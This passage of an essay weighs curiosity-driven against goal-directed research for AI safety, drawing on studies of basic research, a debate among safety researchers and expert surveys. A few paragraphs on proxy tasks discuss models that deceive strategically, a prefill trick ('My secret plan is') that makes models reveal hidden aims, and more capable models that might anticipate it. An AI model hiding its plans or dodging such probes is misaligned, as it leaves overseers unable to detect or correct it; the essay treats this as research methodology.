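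This isn't a reliable correction to the 62%. Between a third and just over half of the oldest papers were in unclassified journals, and excluding them raises the range to about 3% to 39%. The study also shares Hindsight's problem, because it spans only 17 years. For two of the advances, steroids and a treatment that keeps the lungs from collapsing, the share of basic research roughly doubled or more from the newest generation of papers to the oldest, and it might have kept rising over a longer span. Grant and colleagues warn against reading too much into their results, but they show convincingly that the 62% depended on judgments that nobody else could reproduce.

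### Starting from the research

All of these studies started with a success and worked backwards, so they can't show how often research succeeds. Comroe and Dripps, for example, did not count the papers that contributed to no advance. Suppose 62% of their key articles really were basic. If basic research made up 40% of all medical papers at the time, a basic paper was about 2.4 times as likely as a non-basic one to become a key article, but if it made up 80%, a basic paper was less than half as likely.

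Li, Azoulay and Sampat, in *The Applied Value of Public Investments in Biomedical Research* (2017), avoided this problem by starting with grants from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research. They followed more than 365,000 grants awarded over 27 years, including the ones that produced nothing useful. About 10% led directly to a patent, and about 30% produced articles that patents later cited.

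Basic and applied NIH grants were about equally likely to produce work that patents cited. According to BioWorld's *One in three NIH grants will lead to patents*, patents cited work from 35% of the grants aimed at a disease and 30% of the others. *NIH funding helps generate private-sector patents* (2017) reports no significant difference. A five-point gap in such a large sample is unlikely to be chance, but it is small, and much smaller than Hindsight would suggest.

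This is the best evidence here that research without a stated application can be useful at a respectable rate. But it isn't evidence for letting researchers follow their curiosity freely, because a health agency had already chosen these projects from a larger number of proposals. Even the basic ones had to look worthwhile to a panel of experts. Patents are also only a rough sign of usefulness, since many are worthless and many useful discoveries never lead to one.

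In *Public R&D Investments and Private-Sector Patenting*, Azoulay, Graff Zivin and colleagues provide better evidence that the money causes the patents. They used quirks in the NIH's rules that gave some research areas more money for reasons unrelated to how promising they were, and found that the extra funding led companies to patent more. This supports spending on research, but it doesn't show whether curiosity or a practical goal should guide that research.

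*The Dual Frontier* (Jones and Ahmadpoor, 2017) measured how far research is from practical use. A paper that a patent cites is one step away, a paper cited only by that first paper is two steps away, and so on. Kellogg Insight reports that about 80% of the papers with at least one citation connect to a later patent through such a chain. These linked papers are typically two to four steps away.

The 80% is weaker support for premise 5 than it sounds, because long chains of citations are easy to find. If a patent cites 3 papers and every paper cites 30 others, the patent connects to as many as 90 papers at two steps and 2,700 at three. The inventor may have needed only one or two of them. Jones and Ahmadpoor also found that papers and patents right at the boundary between science and invention tend to have much more impact in their own domains. So working close to a practical problem doesn't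 seem to make research less important as science, although good scientists may be more likely to attract inventors' attention.

Watzinger, Krieger and Schnitzer found that patents closer to science are more often either very valuable or nearly worthless. That spread of outcomes should suit a field that can tolerate many failures, but a developer that needs one particular safeguard before a release date may prefer more predictable research.

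### Undirected work and curious people

These studies sorted research by its stated purpose, its funder or its journal, without asking researchers whether they were curious. People can do undirected research for many reasons other than curiosity. A student may take the topic a supervisor suggests, and a professor may continue with a subject because the laboratory already has the equipment.

One of Comroe and Dripps's examples shows the difference between undirected research and research driven by curiosity. In 1909 Shackell invented freeze-drying, which later made it possible to preserve penicillin and blood plasma. Shackell was measuring the water in cattle liver and muscle, and wanted to stop the samples from drying out before the measurement. Nobody had a medical use in mind, so this counts as undirected research, but Shackell invented the method to solve a practical problem in the laboratory.

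Research with a practical goal can also be driven by curiosity. The political scientist Donald Stokes argued in *Pasteur's Quadrant* (1997) that a scientist can pursue deep understanding and a practical goal in the same project. Louis Pasteur helped to found microbiology partly by investigating why fermentation went wrong for alcohol makers. If a study has to label his work either directed or undirected, the label won't show that he pursued both aims.

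The historical record therefore supports basic research more clearly than it supports curiosity. To test whether curiosity predicts useful research, a funder could ask applicants how curious they are about each project they propose, then compare their answers decades later with how useful the projects proved.

### Useful, but too late

Safety researchers also have to consider when the benefit will come. Suppose an undirected project has a 30% chance of eventually producing something useful and a directed one has a 10% chance. If a tenth of the undirected successes and six tenths of the directed ones arrive within ten years, the chance of a useful result in that time is 3% for the undirected project and 6% for the directed one. So if dangerous systems are ten years away, the directed project is twice as likely to produce something useful in time, even though the undirected one is three times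 as likely to do so eventually.

Nobody knows how long safety researchers have, and the delays reported in these studies may not apply to them. A new weapon needs a factory and a new drug needs clinical trials, but a developer can try out a finding about language models in an afternoon. The accidental discovery of emergent misalignment led to possible remedies within the same year.

Delay can also come from slow adoption rather than a lack of understanding. In the 1960s, Graham Liggins was using steroids to study what triggers labour in sheep when he noticed that some lambs born so early that they should have struggled to breathe had well-aerated lungs. He and a colleague published a successful trial of steroid treatment in women in 1972, but Grant and colleagues date its widespread use to 1999. The observation led to a tested treatment within a few years, so most of the 30 years between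 the observation and widespread use came after the trial. Persuading doctors to use what researchers already knew would have helped premature babies much more than greater curiosity.

Vannevar Bush, who directed American science during the Second World War, made the best argument for undirected research even when there is a deadline. He believed that wartime projects such as radar and the atomic bomb succeeded only because they could draw on a large body of earlier research, according to the Manhattan Institute, a think tank. If he was right, people facing a deadline benefit from research that others did out of curiosity years earlier. This is a reason to keep some undirected safety research going in case the deadline is distant, but new research of this kind may come too late if the deadline is near.

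A surprising result sometimes becomes useful quickly. In December 1938 Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann bombarded uranium with neutrons and were astonished to find barium, an element little more than half as heavy. They had split the atom, and the first atomic bomb exploded less than seven years later. A defender of curiosity can fairly cite this as undirected research that produced results soon enough to matter. But the discovery made people more powerful without making them safer, and Project Hindsight counted two nuclear warheads among its 20 successes.

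## How far curiosity should steer safety research

The strong version of the argument for following curiosity is that researchers should use it to choose their questions. In December 2025 several safety researchers debated this, mainly in terms of strategy, in the comments under *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, in which Nanda's team asked the field to check curiosity-driven work on measurable tasks. Bau answered the essay with examples from history.

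### Discoveries that nobody could have planned

Richard Ngo, who previously worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, objected to the essay's reasoning about impact. The essay calls for researchers to have a theory of change, an account of how their work will lead to a good outcome, and encourages them to consider what will produce results within about ten years. Ngo expects this kind of reasoning to steer people away from important discoveries, which often come from open-ended curiosity. He asked readers to imagine Newton or Darwin trying to predict how mechanics or evolution would change the world before inventing the theory.

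Curiosity led Newton to mechanics, though he could not have written a theory of change for it. It also led him to alchemy, which he studied for decades and wrote about a million words on. He could not have told from the strength of his curiosity which subject would change the world.

Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, replied that "the vast, vast majority of progress in the world" comes from incremental work, so people who think they can succeed that way should lean towards it. Nanda agreed. He did not expect anything to "solve" the problem of making AI pursue the right goals, but thought incremental work could greatly reduce the risk. Shah is probably right about where progress comes from, but most research is incremental, so most progress would come from it even if ambitious work achieved more per researcher.

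Ngo then narrowed his claim, saying he wants more research that could reveal something fundamental about intelligence, rather than engineering that makes models behave better or work that mainly influences politicians. Interpretability and the theory of agency are about the only parts of the field he is confident do good. But he does not think everyone will die unless researchers understand intelligence deeply, and he puts the chance of catastrophe below 50%.

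Shah found this combination odd. He believes that in complex situations the chance of success usually follows an S-shaped curve, so modest improvements matter most when the outcome is in doubt. On a standard S-shaped curve, work that would raise a 50% chance of a good outcome to 55% would raise a 2% chance to only 2.4%. Incremental work is therefore more valuable to people who think the odds are about even, while those who expect almost certain disaster have more reason to hope for a breakthrough. This assumes that incremental work helps at all. Ngo doubts that it does so reliably, and thinks that depending on it means depending on luck. Neither he nor Shah offered evidence that would settle their disagreement about how effective ordinary safety work is.

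### Curiosity as a cause of the danger

Wei Dai, a computer scientist whose proposal for digital money preceded Bitcoin, agreed with Ngo that curiosity often drives important discoveries. But he suggested that curiosity had also helped create the danger that safety researchers now face, because it was the main driver of AI progress until money and power took over a few years ago. In 2015, for example, the philosopher Nick Bostrom asked Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, why he worked on AI when he expected governments to use it to terrorise people. Hinton answered that "the prospect of discovery is too sweet".

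Ngo argued for a different history, in which early AI researchers were trying to understand thought, but the field put this aside when it turned to training ever larger networks for better scores. On his account, the field became dangerous when it stopped being curious. He admitted that such explanations are easy to construct after the fact. Hinton is also a counterexample, since he took up neural networks to learn how the brain works.

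Dai also worries about which safety problems people solve. Dai calls a problem legible if company leaders and governments understand it well enough to hold back an AI system until someone solves it. Suppose a company will release its system as soon as a legible problem is solved, while a problem that its leaders don't understand needs five more years of work. If researchers solve the legible problem in two years instead of three, the company releases its system a year earlier, when the other problem is still three years from a solution instead of two. Dai concludes that work on highly legible problems may have negative value, and that making an obscure problem legible is almost as good as solving it.

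In the comments on *Legible vs Illegible AI Safety Problems*, one reader went further than Dai and argued that progress on legible problems often makes illegible ones worse. Another distrusted any argument that opposes a clear improvement because other people will react badly to it. This suspicion is reasonable, because Dai's argument could count against almost any successful safety work. The argument also assumes that companies would delay releasing a system until the legible problem was solved. If they would release it anyway, solving the problem makes the system safer.

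Dai also doubts that curiosity can replace strategy. He argued that when the world changes quickly, people can't rely on intuitions that earlier generations refined by trial and error, and have to reason about consequences instead. Ngo asked where such reasoning had worked well. Dai's examples included the theory of nuclear deterrence and the influence of economics on government policy, but he conceded that good examples were hard to find because people are so bad at such reasoning. Ngo replied that people should therefore rely on it less, and accepted only economics as a fairly solid case.

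Dai's argument is strongest for research that could do irreversible harm. One compromise would be to ask for a theory of change only from researchers whose results might make AI more capable, and let the others explore. This would be hard to apply, because people can't always tell in advance which results those are. Some interpretability findings, for example, have already helped people design better networks.

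Some people think that both curiosity and measurable tasks lead researchers to the wrong problems. In *Abstract advice to researchers tackling the difficult core problems of AGI alignment*, tsvibt argues that the most important problems are hard even to state, so people who work on them struggle to win funding or recognition. tsvibt also argues that tidy empirical and mathematical questions keep researchers on problems that are easy to study, and that ordinary science is too slow. tsvibt advises researchers to invent complete designs for a safe AI and then work out why each one must fail, perhaps five or ten times as often as they otherwise would. This could expose gaps that no observation would reveal, since researchers don't have to wait for something surprising to happen. But tsvibt acknowledges having no evidence for the advice, which comes after about ten years of working on the problem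 and mentoring others with unknown success.

### How much of the field should explore

Nanda's team rejects the strong conclusion for most researchers, but not for all. The team accepts that undirected work may produce the most important insights and wants some of the field to continue with it, though its members disagree about how much. They expect such work to be over-represented relative to its value because many researchers enjoy it most, so they think the next person choosing a project should probably choose something more pragmatic.

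Critics asked what that would achieve. One reader pointed out that a complete understanding of a network might let people guarantee that an AI reports its beliefs honestly, while partial methods seem only to strengthen plans that others already have. Potts adds that even people who think the field overrates analysis should hope that someone is working on the assumption that they are wrong.

The philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce worked out in the 1870s how to divide effort between investigations. Extra work on the same subject usually brings smaller and smaller gains. Researchers should therefore keep moving effort to wherever a little more would achieve the most, until it would achieve the same everywhere.

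Suppose a field has 100 researchers, and the benefit from each kind of work grows with the square root of the number of people doing it. The table compares the best split with one where 90 researchers follow curiosity and 10 work back from a danger.

| Value of curiosity-led work compared with planned work | Best number following curiosity | Benefit lost if 90 do |
|---|---|---|
| Half as valuable | 20 | 29% |
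| Equally valuable | 50 | 11% |
| Twice as valuable | 80 | 1% |

Having too much curiosity would lose the field very little if Ngo is right about its value, but a lot if he is wrong. In all three cases, the field should divide its people among different kinds of work. But the square root is only a convenient assumption, and a field that needed 50 people on one problem before making any progress would have to divide its people differently.

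Peirce also recommended testing an unlikely idea early if the test takes little time or money. This is a good reason to allow small detours, since a researcher who can check a hunch in an afternoon hardly needs to explain how the result would make AI safer.

### A suspicious coincidence

Researchers who love a problem often believe that it is also one of the most important. *Beware surprising and suspicious convergence* (Lewis, 2016) explains why this should make them uneasy. In its example, Oliver argues that donating to the opera is the best way to promote the arts. When Eleanor says she cares more about human welfare, he replies that the opera is best for that too. He could be right, but it is more likely that he claims this because he loves opera than that the same donation happens to be best for both.

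Lewis argues that the best item by one standard is rarely the best by another, even though good qualities often go together. Suppose there are 100 problems whose enjoyment and importance both follow bell curves, with a correlation of 0.5. The most important problem will be about 2.5 standard deviations above average in importance, but the most enjoyable only about 1.25. If each standard deviation of importance triples the value of working on a problem, the most important problem is typically worth four times as much as the most enjoyable.

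But nobody has a reliable list of the most important problems. Lewis himself notes that an indirect sign can be a better guide than a direct estimate if the direct estimate is poor enough. If a researcher's judgment of importance also has a correlation of 0.5 with the truth, using it alone works no better than using enjoyment alone. Using both is better. If the two signs are unrelated, the problem with the highest combined score will be about 1.8 standard deviations above average in importance. The gain is smaller if enjoyment has already influenced the judgment, as Lewis suspects it did for Oliver.

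The usual answer to Lewis is that people do better work on subjects they enjoy. The value of a year's work is roughly:

value = importance of the topic × progress made on it

A researcher who chooses a less important topic therefore has to make up for it with faster progress:

| Importance of the preferred topic, compared with the alternative | Extra progress needed to break even |
|---|---|
| 90% | 11% |
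| 50% | 100% |
| 25% | 300% |
| 10% | 900% |

Experiments on mood suggest that the ordinary gain is at the small end of this range. In 2015 Andrew Oswald, Eugenio Proto and Daniel Sgroi reported that making people happier, for example with a comedy clip, raised their output by about 12% on a paid task of adding up numbers. A 12% gain makes up for working on a topic that is 89% as important as the alternative. But the experiments tested the effect of a good mood, not of interest in the subject, and adding numbers for a few minutes is very different from research.

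The gain could be much larger over a career. Someone who would quit a dull topic after two years but stay with an interesting one for ten would do five times as much work on the interesting one. In an essay presented as a first draft, Brewer also argues that a few people in any role achieve far more than the rest, and that caring about the work may be necessary to become one of them. On this view, fit can easily outweigh up to a tenfold difference in importance.

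Brewer also gives two good replies. First, people often care less about the exact topic than about features of the job that many topics offer, such as working in a close team or getting quick feedback. Second, trying hard may be enough to reach the top 5% in a skill, and only one person in 400 is in the top 5% in both of two unrelated skills. Researchers could therefore identify the important problems first, then look among them for work they enjoy.

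### Three safeguards for exploratory work

Nanda's team recommends three safeguards for projects where curiosity guides day-to-day decisions. Suppose a researcher wants to know why a model's final answer sometimes contradicts the reasoning it just wrote.

The researcher starts by choosing a setting where a discovery is likely to matter for several reasons. A widely used reasoning model is a good choice because such contradictions could mislead users, people who monitor the model and developers investigating a failure. Very small models and models trained to misbehave are less suitable because their quirks may not occur anywhere else. The researcher also prefers settings that few people have studied, because there is more left to find.

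The next step is to set a time limit. The team aims to learn within two weeks whether a direction is promising, though slower experiments need longer. Until then, the researcher can follow any lead but should pause every few days to ask what the main finding is. When the time is up, talking to somebody outside the project helps. If the researcher has nothing to test yet but wants to continue, the team suggests a single extension with its own limit.

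Finally, the researcher tries the insight on a proxy task, a measurable test on today's models that stands in for a safety goal. For example, if a pattern of internal activity seems to come before the contradictions, the researcher could use it to predict which new answers will contain one, and compare those predictions with the predictions of another AI model that only reads the text. If the text-only model does just as well, the researcher may have learned something about the network but has not shown that looking inside it helps with this task.

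The evidence is strongest for proxy tasks, which revealed weaknesses in sparse autoencoders that measures of reconstruction accuracy had missed. The evidence for choosing a relevant setting comes from a handful of cases, such as the contrast between emergent misalignment and grokking.

Nobody seems to have tested the time limit. It may help people who underestimate how long a puzzle will tempt them, as players did in the card game described earlier, but it also rules out insights that take longer. Suppose 10% of puzzles lead to an insight after two weeks, another 10% only after six months, and the rest never. A researcher who always stops at two weeks gets an insight about every 20 weeks. One who continues for up to six months gets one about every 118 weeks. The two-week limit is better unless a slow insight is worth at least eleven times as much as a quick one, though Ngo might well think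 it is worth that much.

### What a proxy task can get wrong

The team warns that people who work too hard on a proxy may fit its quirks. Its example is a lie detector that catches a model only when the model writes something like "I should lie now". Such a detector could score perfectly on a test and still miss a model that deceives strategically.

The team lets researchers choose the task after exploring, but this creates another risk. If a researcher tries a useless insight on 20 tasks, and it has a 5% chance of appearing to work on each, there is a 64% chance it will appear to work on at least one. Retesting on fresh data would catch most of these flukes.

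Future models may also behave differently from the ones that researchers can test today. One reader gave the example of forcing a model to begin its answer with words like "My secret plan is", which can make current models reveal things they would otherwise hide. A more capable model might expect the trick, so the reader suggested testing methods on models that researchers have deliberately taught to recognise it. A defender of the essay replied that such models could be used to test a specific prediction, but doubted that people would discover much by exploring them freely. The two largely agreed that free exploration works better in real models.

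Some important questions have no good proxy yet. Another commenter would let researchers continue without one if they can explain why a proxy is hard to find and why the work is still worthwhile. This seems fair, but it allows anyone with a persuasive explanation to continue, and people are good at finding persuasive explanations for work they enjoy.

In *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, a 2026 blog post, yogesh raises a more basic objection. The post argues that interpretability researchers who try both to understand a model and to improve a score soon end up only improving the score. Studying a model's internals takes extra work, but the results have to compete with simpler methods that avoid it, so projects survive because they beat a baseline, whether or not they taught anybody anything. The post's example is a tool Anthropic released in May 2026 that translates a model's internal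 activity into ordinary sentences. Anthropic acknowledged that the tool could describe things that were not there, and that nobody could tell which part of the activity had led to a given sentence. So it might help people monitor a model without helping them understand it.

Judging research by proxy tasks is risky, because an insight that performs worse than a simple method today might be the basis of a better method later. But a proxy task can also measure understanding, as the hidden-objective experiment did, and the sparse autoencoder work shows that avoiding practical tasks doesn't guarantee understanding. Researchers could report both task performance and understanding, and keep some projects that do well on only one.

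### Hamming's question

The mathematician Richard Hamming questioned people's choice of problems more bluntly. In a 1986 talk, he described eating lunch with the chemists at Bell Labs and asking them what the important problems in their field were. A week or so later he asked which important problems they were working on. Eventually he asked why they were doing their work if it was not important and was unlikely to lead to anything important. The chemists soon stopped welcoming him at lunch. But one of them, Dave McCall, later told Hamming that he had thought about the question all summer. He had not changed his research, but he believed the thinking had been worthwhile, and he went on to lead his department.

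This is only one success, and McCall might have done well anyway. The question also doesn't help people who are wrong about what is important. It helps by making people say separately what they think is important and what they have chosen to work on, so they can notice when the two differ.

Hamming thought a problem was important only if there was a reasonable way to attack it. For that reason he did not count time travel, even though it would change the world. He said that most great scientists keep 10 to 20 important problems in mind, and drop everything else when they see a new way to attack one. A safety researcher could keep a similar list, based on an argument about what matters, and use surprising results to notice when a problem on it has become easier to attack.

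### Asking experts for a ranking

A field can also ask many people what matters instead of leaving each researcher to decide. O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025), in *Expert Survey*, a report from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, listed 105 areas of technical research and asked 53 experts to rate those they knew about. The experts gave each area a score from 1 to 5 for importance, according to how strongly they agreed that solving its main problems would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm. They scored its tractability by how strongly they agreed that another $10 million over two years would bring measurable progress. The researchers then multiplied the two averages:

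promise = importance × tractability

Research on how abilities emerge as models grow ranked first, with expert ratings of 5.00 for importance and 4.25 for tractability, and a combined score of 21.25. Six of the top ten areas involved better tests for dangerous abilities. Experts rated eight other areas, including some research on the inner workings of models, as very important but not tractable at that level of funding. These ratings are not a reason to abandon such research, and O'Brien and colleagues suggest that these areas need larger programmes lasting several years.

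The exact ranking of the areas means very little. Only about a tenth of the invited experts took part. Only three rated the importance of the top area, and four rated its tractability. If individual ratings typically vary by about one point, an average of three is uncertain by about 0.6 points, which is more than the gap in importance between the first- and fifth-ranked areas.

A more serious problem is that people mostly rated their own fields. O'Brien and colleagues had recruited many of them because they had written key papers in those fields, and 52 of the 53 gave at least one area a score of 4 or more for both importance and tractability. The scale also hides large differences, because an expert who thinks one area matters a hundred times as much as another may strongly agree that both matter and give each a 5.

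Other groups have asked experts different questions. Irregular's *Introducing AI Security Priorities*, which drew on more than 20 experts, lists priorities separately by importance and by cost-effectiveness, making it easier to see where the two conflict. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* covers 24 kinds of harm. Experts thought each would still have more than a 5% chance of becoming catastrophic if governments and companies took pragmatic precautions. The paper helps people who want to start from a harm, but someone still has to work out which research would prevent it.

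### Writing predictions down

Researchers can check how surprising a result is by recording what they expect before they see it. Relying on memory afterwards is less accurate. In the 1970s Baruch Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth asked students how likely various outcomes were before President Nixon visited China and the Soviet Union. Afterwards, the students tended to overestimate the probabilities they had given to events they believed had happened. A researcher with the same bias will feel that a result was obvious and overlook what it could have taught them.

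A record of predictions can also reveal a problem that never felt surprising. Suppose a team makes 40 independent predictions with 90% confidence. About four should fail. If 12 do, the team is almost certainly overconfident, even though each failure might have seemed like bad luck at the time. If 90% confidence were justified, 12 or more would fail less than once in 2,000 times. The method still depends on someone choosing important questions to make predictions about.

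*AutoDiscovery* (Agarwal, Majumder and colleagues, 2025) automated the whole process. The program gives a language model a dataset but no research question. The model proposes a hypothesis, writes code to test it and reads the result. The program asks the model several times whether the hypothesis is true, before and after it sees the result, and calculates the Bayesian surprise from the answers.

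For example, suppose the model answers yes 8 times out of 10 before the test and once out of 10 afterwards. The program starts with one imaginary yes and one no, so its estimate before the test is 9 out of 12, or 75%. Adding the later answers gives 10 out of 22, or 45%, which counts as a surprise because the estimate has crossed 50%. If the model had answered yes 4 times afterwards, the estimate would have fallen only to 59%, and the result would not have counted. The program looks for more hypotheses near those that led to surprises, while still trying some in less explored directions.

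Agarwal and colleagues ran the program on 21 datasets, from biology to finance, with 500 hypotheses for each. It found 5 to 29% more surprises than other ways of searching. People with advanced degrees in science or engineering judged more than 500 hypotheses from four of the datasets, and found 67% of the program's discoveries surprising. When the program instead searched for hypotheses that the model rated as surprising, interesting or useful, people found 11%, 15% and 21% of them surprising. So comparing beliefs before and after a test worked far better than asking the model whether something was surprising.

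Some of the surprises may still be false alarms. Reviewers checked 175 experiments on one dataset and found that about 98% were valid and correctly carried out, so faulty code rarely caused the surprises. But testing 500 false hypotheses at the usual 5% threshold should produce about 25 that pass by chance, and a search for surprises will tend to pick those out.

The search for surprise did not find more useful results. On a scale from 0 to 1, the human raters gave its discoveries an average of 0.79 for usefulness and 0.73 for interest, compared with 0.78 to 0.80 and 0.73 to 0.76 for the other three searches. Agarwal and colleagues suspect the ratings are so similar because people have no clear idea what "interesting" and "useful" mean. If so, the experiment can't show whether surprising results are more useful. A better test would be to give the discoveries to people who have a decision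 to make and count how often the discoveries change what they decide.
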